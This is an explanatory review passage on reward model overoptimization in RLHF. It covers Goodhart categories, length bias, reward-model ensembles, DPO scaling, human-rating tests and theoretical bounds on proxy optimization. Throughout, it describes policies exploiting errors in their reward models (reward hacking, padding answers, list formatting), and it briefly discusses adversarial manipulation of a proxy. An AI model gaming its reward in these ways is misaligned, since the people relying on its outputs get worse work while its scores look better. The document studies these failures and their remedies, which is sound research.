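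The most reliable procedure restarted from the original policy in every round and trained a new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, and the policy got more gold reward at a given KL divergence. If α and β had stayed constant, a restarted policy would have followed the same curve each time, so at least one of them must have changed. The improvements shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

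The formula describes a policy that continues each round from where the last one ended. When Wolf and colleagues tried this, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The formula allows this if each round runs too long, because a round that goes far past its peak lowers the total. Wolf and colleagues also report that the policy's responses had become less varied by then, so later rounds had less variety to learn from. The formula omits this effect because it calculates each round's gain as if no earlier round had happened.

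Their best evidence on extremal Goodhart comes from a version in which the policy restarted each round and the reward model learned only from the latest comparisons, so it had no more data than in the first round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero at KL divergences above roughly 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive at high KL divergences. The main difference was which policy had produced the responses. The extremal explanation requires this improvement, and the experiment could have failed to show it, although this version had only four runs where most others had eight.

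Wolf and colleagues also put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale and compared their whole distributions. The distributions became more alike as the policy approached the responses used to train the reward model, then less alike as it moved away from them. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the proxy scores differed from the gold scores only by independent noise.

The taxonomy contributed little to this experiment. Bai and colleagues had already used repeated rounds in 2022 because their reward model lacked data on high-scoring responses. Wolf and colleagues cite the 2022 scaling laws and Krakovna's article on specification gaming, but not the four categories.

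### Causal Goodhart and long answers

Gao and colleagues treat causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart and expect the two to look similar in their experiments, so they make no separate prediction for causal Goodhart. In their example, informative answers tend to be both better and longer. The reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no better.

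They also used answer length to illustrate extremal Goodhart. In that example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, but at some point beyond that range, extra length stops helping. In other experiments with the same prompts, they had seen optimized policies give very long answers where a short one would have been better, which fits both explanations.

To tell them apart, someone has to lengthen an answer without changing its content. Suppose quality depends only on informativeness, and length is the sum of informativeness and an independent factor with the same variance. By the regressional identity, answers that are naturally 2 units longer than average have an average quality of 1, but padding an average answer by 2 units leaves its quality at 0.

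Best-of-n can only choose among answers the starting policy has written, so in this example it gets the gain of 1. This agrees with Manheim and Garrabrant, who say that a mistake about causes produces regressional or extremal effects when nobody intervenes. Reinforcement learning could teach the policy to pad, and its answers should then be worse than best-of-n's at the same proxy score. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods this way, reinforcement learning had the lower gold reward at first but later reached the higher peak, so the comparison doesn't show whether the policy learned to pad.

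Manheim and Garrabrant also differ from Gao and colleagues on the effects they expect from causal Goodhart. They write that extreme interventions can be less effective than moderate ones and that going further can be counterproductive. If so, a fall in the gold reward could result from causal as well as extremal Goodhart.

Later researchers studied the length problem directly, mostly under the names "spurious correlation" and "confounding". *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that changes to PPO did little to reduce the dominance of length, suggesting that the reward model was the source. One remedy was to balance the training comparisons so that length no longer predicted which response people preferred. On the STACK dataset, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting policy, and they did better in later preference comparisons. On the RLCD dataset, the reward model's scores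 stayed strongly correlated with length even after balancing. The STACK result is what one would expect if length had been a proxy for something else, but the RLCD result shows that balancing doesn't reliably remove the problem.

Other papers changed the reward model itself. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) assumes that confounding causes the length bias and gives separate parts of the model separate features to learn. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains the reward model with a causal constraint that is meant to cover many misleading features, not only length. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), the new reward model's average score hardly varied between shorter and longer answers to mathematical problems, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. But this test groups existing answers by length instead of padding the same answers.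 If longer solutions were better on some set of problems, a good reward model should score them higher.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to the example of informative answers. The simulated people care only about content, but a common cause makes content and length rise together. Ordinary regression on estimated content and length gives length a weight of about 0.53, so a policy could gain about 0.53 in reward for each unit of padding without people preferring its answers any more. A causal method first removes the part of both estimated content and preference that length can predict, and then gives length a weight of about 0. Because the simulation fixes the true effect of length at zero, it shows how causal Goodhart can arise in a learned reward, but not how much of the problem in real reward models is due to causal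 Goodhart.

Someone could connect this work with the 2022 curves by fitting α and β for an ordinary reward model and for one corrected for length, using the same policy and gold model. If length is only a stand-in for informativeness, the correction should narrow the gap between proxy and gold reward from the start of optimization. If length helps up to a point, the correction should matter mainly later on.

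### Adversarial Goodhart

Gao and colleagues say that adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They did not expect to see it, because they considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy this way. They advise caution in extrapolating from their scaling laws, which may break down once models are strong enough to do so.

The warning doesn't specify how capable a model would have to be, or whether the gold reward would then fall faster or sooner, so a curve that keeps fitting is not evidence against it. Gao and colleagues suggest that adversarial Goodhart might come with sudden changes that break the trends, but such changes would not be enough to identify it, because Pan and colleagues had already found abrupt drops in true reward with simple agents.

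It is also unclear what would count as an adversary in this experiment, since the category requires an agent with a goal of its own. The 2022 policies were trained only to raise the proxy score, and nobody had evidence that they pursued anything else. The coding agents of 2026 are more likely to show this kind of failure, but to recognize it, researchers would need evidence of an agent's goal, which they cannot get from a curve of gold reward against KL divergence.

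## Why did the paper become a standard reference, and has its curve held up?

Later researchers borrowed the gold reward model, KL divergence as the horizontal axis, the fitted formulas and the word "overoptimization" from Gao and colleagues. Several groups also repeated parts of the experiment with other models. In most of these experiments the true score again rose and then fell, but far fewer experiments have tested the formulas.

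### What later work borrowed

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the gold model because human feedback is expensive. It likens human judgement to a very large reward model, so training a small model to imitate a large one resembles training a reward model on people's choices. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses a gold model to find the proxy score at which one of its comparison methods should stop optimizing.

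Later papers also adopted the horizontal axis. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues plot KL divergence on a square-root scale and call this common practice. Fewer papers adopted the formulas. Coste and colleagues describe their reproduction of the 2022 results as qualitative, and Rafael Rafailov and colleagues made the main attempt to refit a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

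Rafailov and colleagues credit Gao and colleagues with coining "reward over-optimization", though Manheim and Garrabrant had already used the word "overoptimization" in 2018. Its meaning has become looser. Rafailov and colleagues use the term whether true quality falls or only levels off. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) uses it interchangeably with "reward hacking". In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues list it with "reward hacking" and "reward gaming" as names for a policy exploiting errors in its reward model.

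Other authors now treat the findings as background knowledge. Lambert teaches the peak and decline as the recurring shape of RLHF training runs and credits the 2022 paper with formalizing it. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that policies exploit a reward model more easily if it is small or was trained on little data.

### Why this paper

Stiennon and colleagues had measured a decline in human preference two years earlier, so being first does not explain the paper's standing. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks it eighth among the most influential papers from ICML 2023, based on citations in research papers and patents, but gives no citation count. Every paper in the ranking appeared at ICML, so publication there can't explain the paper's rank.

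The paper's timing probably helped it become a standard reference. The preprint came out in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Many more groups then began training policies against reward models and needed to know when to stop. The same timing would have favoured Bai and colleagues' paper of April 2022, but it measured overoptimization only as a small part of a long report on building an assistant. Coste and colleagues call the October paper the only systematic study of the problem. That is reasonable for language models, although Pan and colleagues had systematically varied capability in other environments earlier that year.

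OpenAI's reputation may have attracted readers, but its gold model was not public, which hindered follow-up work. Coste and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with open models.

The explanation with the most visible support is that the design is cheap to copy. Coste and colleagues' largest best-of-n experiment drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring these 12.5 million responses took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. Paying people to judge them would have been far too expensive. The design also suits researchers testing a remedy, who need an experiment in which overoptimization reliably appears when the remedy is absent.

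### The rise and fall with other models

The table lists five experiments that used different models or stand-ins for the true objective. For example, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports a dialogue experiment, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used Meta's OPT models.

| Experiment | Policy | Target of optimization | Stand-in for the true objective |
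|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on a gold model's labels | Gold reward model, 7 billion |
| *Scalable Ensembling* | OPT, 1.3 billion | Reward model, 1.3 billion | Gold reward model, 6.7 billion |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | T5 and PaLM 2 | Reward models of 220 million to 3 billion, trained mostly on human comparisons | Larger T5 reward model; PaLM 2 as a judge |
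| Moskovitz and colleagues | GPT-2 | Two automatic scores | Average of other automatic scores |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion | Human comparisons, without a separate reward model | GPT-4 as a judge |

In all five, the true score fell in at least some settings after enough optimization, so the decline is not unique to GPT-3 or to OpenAI's reward models.

Coste and colleagues also tested whether the result depends on the gold model's perfectly consistent labels. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons, because human labellers typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. Optimizing against a single reward model still led to overoptimization.

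Moskovitz and colleagues found the same shape with proxies that were not trained on preferences. Their policy wrote the next line of a conversation. One proxy, METEOR, measures how closely the line's wording matches a reference reply. The other measures whether the line has the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. When they trained the policy on either proxy alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the proxy value at the peak the *proxy point*.

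The two proxies also affected each other. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from all their runs, and its highest point lay at different proxy values from the peaks for each proxy considered separately. Developers who combine several reward models therefore can't find a safe stopping point for each one separately.

The remedy Moskovitz and colleagues propose keeps the policy as close as possible to where it started while holding each proxy's score at its proxy point. An adjustable weight on each proxy pushes the score up when it is below the proxy point and down when it is above. This method got better evaluation scores than ordinary PPO with fixed weights, and setting the proxy points 10% higher or lower made the results worse. But finding the proxy points requires measuring the true objective, and they acknowledge that all their methods need some access to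 it.

### Whether ensembles prevent the fall

A policy can exploit a mistake in one reward model, but several models might not all make the same mistake. Coste and colleagues tested this with *ensembles* of five reward models. They trained the models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the part that outputs the score. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

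Suppose all five models give response A a score of 1, while response B gets 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Ranking by the mean puts B ahead, by 1.2 to 1, but ranking by the lowest score puts A ahead, by 1 to 0. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also puts A ahead, because B's variance of 2.16 reduces its score to 0.12, below A's 1. The last two methods are *conservative* because they penalise responses whose scores vary between models.

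With best-of-n sampling, up to about 8.4 nats, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization under either conservative method. Averaging the reward models still led to overoptimization when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. With PPO, the conservative methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it.

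Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then trained each one as a reward model five times for each of three tasks, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, for instance, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

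The reward models disagreed much more once optimization began. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining were more alike and tended to overrate the same responses. The members of an ensemble like the one Coste and colleagues used share their pretraining, so their errors vary less than they could if each member had been pretrained separately.

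Ensembles of reward models did better when their members were pretrained separately. Summaries chosen by single reward models of the largest size had a win rate of 85.3% against the starting policy's summaries in the best-of-n experiments on Reddit summaries, according to the larger T5 judge. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles with separate pretraining. Under reinforcement learning, the judge's score often fell for single models and for ensembles with shared pretraining. With separate pretraining, it fell only for the smallest reward models.

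Even the best ensembles rewarded some bad habits. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked five of them:

- The assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the training comparisons had that format.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- These summaries also copied more from the original posts. The longest series of characters that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed, doubled in length.
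- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- The same news summaries left out more of the numbers.

Every member of the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so combining the scores did not help. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but not when responses are far from the training data, where all the members can make the same error. This closely resembles the extremal Goodhart effect, but they cite Krakovna's article on specification gaming rather than the taxonomy.

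The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n, which stays fairly close to the starting policy, but they too saw the gold reward fall under PPO without a KL penalty. *UMM-RM* lists later attempts to make ensembles use fewer resources or be more varied, including sharing most parameters between models and averaging the models' parameters.

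### The formula without a separate reward model

The experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, used methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It starts from a formula for the policy that best balances a reward r against a KL penalty of strength b. That policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

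π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/b).

Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = b log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every response to a given prompt. Any policy therefore implies a reward, and DPO adjusts the policy until its implied reward fits the comparisons. There is no separate proxy score to watch during training.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and used the policy's win rate in place of the gold reward. As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Under weak penalties, most runs did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data.

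They then fitted the win rates with the 2022 reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the 2022 best-of-n formula plus a constant, fitted about as well. The data therefore support using d as the variable, but they don't show that the formula needs the logarithm.

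The invented reinforcement learning curve used earlier, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, shows why the formula is hard to tell apart from a quadratic in d. Between 1 and 49 nats, a well-chosen quadratic in d stays within 0.03 of the curve, while the closest quadratic in KL is off by as much as 0.08. The formula and the quadratic in d differ clearly only at larger KL; at 100 nats, the formula gives 0.39 and the quadratic 0.15. Choosing between them requires precise measurements well past the peak, where developers have little reason to train.

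### Larger models and KL penalties

Later experiments support the finding that larger proxies withstand more optimization. Coste and colleagues got higher final gold rewards from larger reward models, and ensembles helped at every size they tried. Rafailov and colleagues' smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while their largest was less prone to it and showed little or no decline under IPO. But each study used only three model sizes, too few to test the logarithmic trend in β that Gao and colleagues reported.

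Larger reward models did not remove the problem either. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models of all three sizes gave their own best-of-n choices much higher scores than separately pretrained models did.

Other evidence also weighs against judging a reward model by its accuracy alone. Gao and colleagues had suspected that proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust. In DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between how accurately the implied reward predicted people's choices and how good the policy was. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that in RLHF, a reward model that ranks every response correctly can produce a worse policy than a less accurate one, although a perfect ranking is always optimal in best-of-n. A reward model's usefulness therefore depends on the optimization method as well as its accuracy.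 Coste and colleagues encountered a related problem in practice when PPO progressed so slowly with their largest reward models that they doubled the number of training steps.

The 2022 result that a larger policy does not overoptimize sooner remains largely untested. Coste and colleagues used a single policy size. In DPO the same network is both the policy and the implied reward model, so Rafailov and colleagues' size comparison can't separate the effect of policy size from that of reward model size.

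Coste and colleagues' results with single reward models roughly agree with the earlier finding that the KL penalty acts like early stopping. A coefficient of 0.2 prevented the decline but noticeably reduced the final gold reward. With a conservative ensemble, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent the decline and barely reduced the final reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues question the usual way of drawing such curves, which is to record the KL divergence and reward as a run progresses, as Coste and colleagues did. A policy that reaches 20 nats midway through a run may not be the best policy available at 20 nats, because longer training under a suitable penalty might find a better one. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each penalty strength. Gao and colleagues, however, had found no such advantage in gold reward from using a penalty.

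### Newer models and human raters

Experiments with repeated rounds of training also reproduced the decline, as did Wolf and colleagues in 2025. By 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* was using a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study the effect of the amount of training data. But even a larger gold model is only a substitute for human judgement, and Eisenstein and colleagues showed how much the choice of judge can matter. Their larger T5 judge had been trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. Judgements from PaLM 2, which had not been trained on them, revealed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the policy worse. This supports Gao and colleagues' warning that a gold model related to the reward model can understate overoptimization.

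Tasks with known answers can be scored without a judge. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The table shows three early checkpoints from a 476-step run, with accuracy measured on 84 held-out examples.

| Training step | Approximate KL divergence | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
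|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.001 | −0.35 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.002 | −0.34 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.007 | −0.09 | 33% |

By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples had fallen by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 answers wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

The gold reward in the 2022 curves always rises before it falls, and these checkpoints show no rise. A rise could have occurred before step 15, and 84 examples give only a rough estimate of accuracy. The KL values are also tiny compared with those in the 2022 curves, but the two sets may not be comparable, because some training software reports KL divergence per word fragment instead of per response. Even so, a developer who expected some improvement before any harm would have been badly misled.

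Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) ran the most direct test with human ratings in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They used existing sets of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They gave more weight to the items with high proxy scores, instead of training a model, and calculated how much the average human rating improved. In most of these tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the other raters' average as the true objective. In another, the proxy was GPT-4o's score.

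For a small amount of this reweighting, they derive

gain in human rating ≈ A√KL + B·KL.

This has the same form as the 2022 best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A measures how closely the proxy and the human ratings move together, and B corrects for how that relationship changes as high-scoring items gain weight. Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the other 70%.

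| Items and proxy | Average error at 0.10 nats with A alone | With A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human proxy | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o proxy | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translations, human proxy | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Stories, human proxy | 0.0162 | 0.0148 |

The rows use different rating scales, so the two errors can be compared only within a row. Including B reduced the error in every row, though only slightly for stories. This is good evidence that the formula describes the start of the curve when people are the judges.

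Choi and colleagues' main tests, however, stop at a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, and their furthest ones, on summaries, stop at 0.20, about as far as best-of-2 goes. They say that a negative B means the gains are beginning to level off and doesn't predict a later decline. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO and used another reward model to judge it. Its estimated gain was about half what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same KL divergence.

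Evidence from human judgments for the decline still comes mainly from work like Stiennon and colleagues', who tested policies far beyond the peak but did not fit a formula. Choi and colleagues fitted a formula but stopped long before any peak.

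## Can the overoptimization curve be derived from theory?

Gao and colleagues chose their two formulas for their fit to the data, so other models need not follow them. A derivation from stated assumptions would show when to expect the same shape. Theorists have derived the rise in reward and a ceiling on it, but they derive a fall only by adding assumptions about where the proxy is wrong or how good the starting policy is.

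### The square-root limit

Suppose the rewards of the starting policy's responses are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If an optimized policy has a KL divergence of at most K from the starting policy, its average reward is at most μ + σ√(2K).

1. For any quantity f, the average of f under the optimized policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy. With the policy's actual KL divergence in place of K, the gap between the two sides is itself a KL divergence, from the starting policy reweighted by e^f to the optimized one, so it cannot be negative.
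2. Let f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward and t is any positive number. For a bell curve, the average of e^f under the starting policy is exp(t²σ²/2). Therefore t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.
3. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit is 2σ at 2 nats and 4σ at 8 nats. A policy that multiplies each response's original probability by e^(tR), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, reaches the limit exactly. Best-of-n comes close. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages 3.24σ above the mean, and the limit at the corresponding 5.9 nats is 3.44σ.

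For bell-curve rewards, this confirms Bai and colleagues' guess that the square root is an upper limit, however far the policy moves. The limit applies to both the gold reward and the proxy, but it doesn't determine whether the gold reward keeps rising, levels off or collapses.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the same limit holds for any reward whose tails are no fatter than a bell curve's. That covers every bounded reward, although reward models usually have no built-in bound on their scores. With somewhat fatter tails, the limit becomes σ√(2K) + cK, where c measures how fat they are. Fatter tails allow more reward at the same KL divergence, which is dangerous if the proxy's errors have fat tails.

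### When the best-of-n formula overstates the distance

The usual formula for best-of-n's KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is exact only if no two draws tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound in general. The bound can be far above the true divergence when a policy has few possible responses, because the same response will often be drawn twice.

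Suppose the starting policy answers yes or no with equal probability, and the proxy prefers yes. With many draws, best-of-n almost always answers yes, and its true KL divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws and keeps growing as n increases.

The formula is nearly exact when every response is improbable. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 1,000 draws, a δ of one in 20 million keeps the error below 0.1 nats. Any particular paragraph-long answer is usually much less likely than that, but a one-word answer may not be. So on tasks with short answers, a graph that uses the formula can place best-of-n much too far to the right. The square-root limit remains valid, because overestimating K only loosens it.

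### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

The square-root limit doesn't account for how much the proxy's designers know about the true objective. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias include this knowledge in a simple selection model. The model has a large set of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from the same bell curve. A prompt makes a random fraction p of them admissible as answers. Someone has compared M pairs of responses, choosing the pairs without knowing the rewards or which prompt would come up. The policy uses these comparisons to pick one of the admissible responses.

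M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. The policy knows nothing about the rest, so choosing one of them yields an average reward of μ, as the starting policy does. On average, no more than 2pM of the compared responses are admissible. Even a policy that always found the best of these could not expect to gain more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Together with the square-root limit, this gives

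gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound holds however the proxy is trained and whether the labels are consistent or noisy. To show that a policy can nearly reach it, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives their complete ranking if the labels are consistent. The policy then draws about e^K of the admissible ones at random and picks the highest-ranked, which uses at most K nats. When K and p√M are both large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound.

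They advise letting K grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller K wastes information from the comparisons, while a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by only about 2.3 nats. The advice does not give an actual value for K, because p is a stylized measure of how far comparisons from one prompt help with another.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A 4-billion-parameter policy generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. They applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n. They also tried reweighting the same responses exponentially by proxy score, which approximates reinforcement learning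 with a KL penalty but requires no policy training.

For the smallest proxy, with consistent labels and best-of-n, they fitted a straight line to the peak gold reward against each of four functions of M. R² is the share of the variation in peak gold reward that each line explains.

| Function of M | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for this proxy they don't distinguish log M from √log M. With noisy labels, log M fits slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. Over the range tested, log M goes from 6.4 to 12.6 and √log M from 2.5 to 3.6, and the relationship between them is almost linear, so separating them would require a much wider range of M or very precise measurements. For the two larger proxies with consistent labels, however, statistical tests favoured √log M.

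Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so increasing M also increased the number of prompts, from two in the smallest data set to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement could come from the variety of prompts instead of the number of comparisons, and the fits do not separate the two effects. The gold scores were also skewed toward low scores, rather than bell-shaped, on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. The fits therefore support the square root of log M as a description of the peak's height, but they only partly test the model behind it.

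### Does the model predict a fall?

The fits use only the highest gold reward for each proxy, so they do not test what happens beyond the peak. The selection model predicts a plateau. Its lower bound holds for every K, including values far above log M, so the gain never drops back to zero.

The reason is that the proof uses the expected gold reward given the comparisons as its proxy, so a policy's average proxy score equals its average gold reward. A larger K gives the policy more options without taking any away, so neither the best proxy score nor the corresponding gold reward can fall. The warning against too large a K therefore has no force in this model. It does apply to proxies that estimate the gold reward incorrectly from the comparisons, as real reward models may, but the model doesn't describe those errors.

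Mroueh gets closer to a fall by making an assumption about those mistakes. Suppose the proxy overestimates the gold reward, by an amount that grows at least as fast as δ times a KL divergence. Then

gold gain ≤ σ√(2K₁) − δK₂,

where K₁ is the KL divergence of the policy optimized against the proxy, and K₂ is that of a policy optimized equally hard against the gold reward. Mroueh presents this as an explanation of the dip that Gao and colleagues measured. It resembles their best-of-n formula, α√KL − β·KL, although it contains two different divergences.

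The fall in gold reward comes entirely from the assumption about overestimation, which fails in the simplest case, where the proxy's error is independent Gaussian noise. The overestimation then grows in proportion to the strength of optimization, but K₂ grows with its square, so no fixed δ can hold as optimization gets stronger. This agrees with the regressional identity, under which such noise never makes the gold reward fall.

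Bounding the proxy's error also limits how far the gold score can fall. Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than ε on any response. As n grows, best-of-n's average proxy score cannot fall, and its average gold score stays within ε of its average proxy score. The average gold score can therefore drop by at most 2ε from any earlier value. A large drop requires large errors on some responses, though those responses may be rare.

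### Rare errors and coverage

Reward models can make large errors on rare responses and still look accurate on average. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this for a true reward between 0 and some maximum. ε² now denotes the proxy's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. They also define *coverage*, which measures how much a good policy would have to increase the probability of responses the starting policy already gives. Coverage is favourable if the starting policy often writes good answers.

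Their limit on how far best-of-n falls short of that good policy has two main terms. One shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The other grows as ε√n. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times more probable, so it can multiply the mean squared error by at most n and the typical error by at most √n.

A hypothetical example shows how the two effects produce a peak. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible proxy score. The other responses have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy scores them all correctly. The proxy's root-mean-square error is only 0.01.

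| Responses drawn (n) | Average true score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 |

The worthless response rarely appears among 100 draws but almost always appears among 100,000, and best-of-n then selects it because the proxy scores it highest. This is extremal Goodhart in Garrabrant's sense. As in his 2017 circle example, the quality of the selected response falls because the example specifies where the proxy is wrong. The same average error would have done no harm if the proxy had mistakenly given its highest score to an excellent response.

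Huang and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any large enough n. For each n and each level of error, they construct a starting policy, a proxy and a true reward for which the loss is roughly ε√n. This is a worst case, and the construction can differ for each n. The theorem therefore shows that a fall is possible even when the average error is low, but not that a given reward model will produce one.

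Even at the best choice of n, best-of-n can lose more than necessary. As the error ε shrinks, its worst-case loss falls only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's loss falls in proportion to ε. Cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 would reduce best-of-n's loss by a factor of 100 and the best possible method's by a factor of 1,000.

Huang and colleagues propose a method that reaches the better rate. It ignores responses whose proxy score is below a threshold and raises the probability of the others in proportion to how far their scores exceed it. A separate setting caps the increase for any response, so drawing more candidates no longer increases reliance on the proxy. The guaranteed level of performance then stays the same however large the number of candidates, n, becomes, though developers still have to choose the cap.

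They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with the small model Phi-3-Mini as the starting policy. With the weakest of four reward models and 8,192 draws, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% from the starting policy's level, while the new method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. Whether best-of-n fell below the starting policy thus depended on the reward model, and the new method helped most when that model was weak.

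### When the starting policy is better than an arbitrary outcome

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a fall without specifying the proxy's errors. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward. That reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

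Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. The first is a policy chosen without any information, such as that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies still, which achieves nothing but does little damage. The second is a capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. It may rearrange the world into a state that people would hate. They assume that the first baseline is much better than the second, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

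Their first theorem gives the minimum amount of information that a proxy must contain about the designer's wishes to avoid catastrophe:

bits required ≥ (1/a) × D.

Here *a* is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over possible environments. *D* is a KL divergence that grows as the arbitrary baseline gets closer to zero. The factor 1/*a* appears because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes in case most turn out to be impossible.

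For example, suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary baseline (including an allowance for its variation) is 0.001, and a is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A single comparison between two outcomes gives at most one bit, so getting them from comparisons alone would take at least 4 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues argue that real systems would need vastly more, but nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

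Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, covers weaker optimization. However few bits the designer can supply, optimizing some proxy to some limited strength does better than any uninformed policy. The theorem requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. If all uninformed policies also look equally good in advance, the two theorems together imply a rise and a fall, in which optimizing a proxy with too little information can improve on the starting point at first, but optimizing the same proxy without limit ends in catastrophe.

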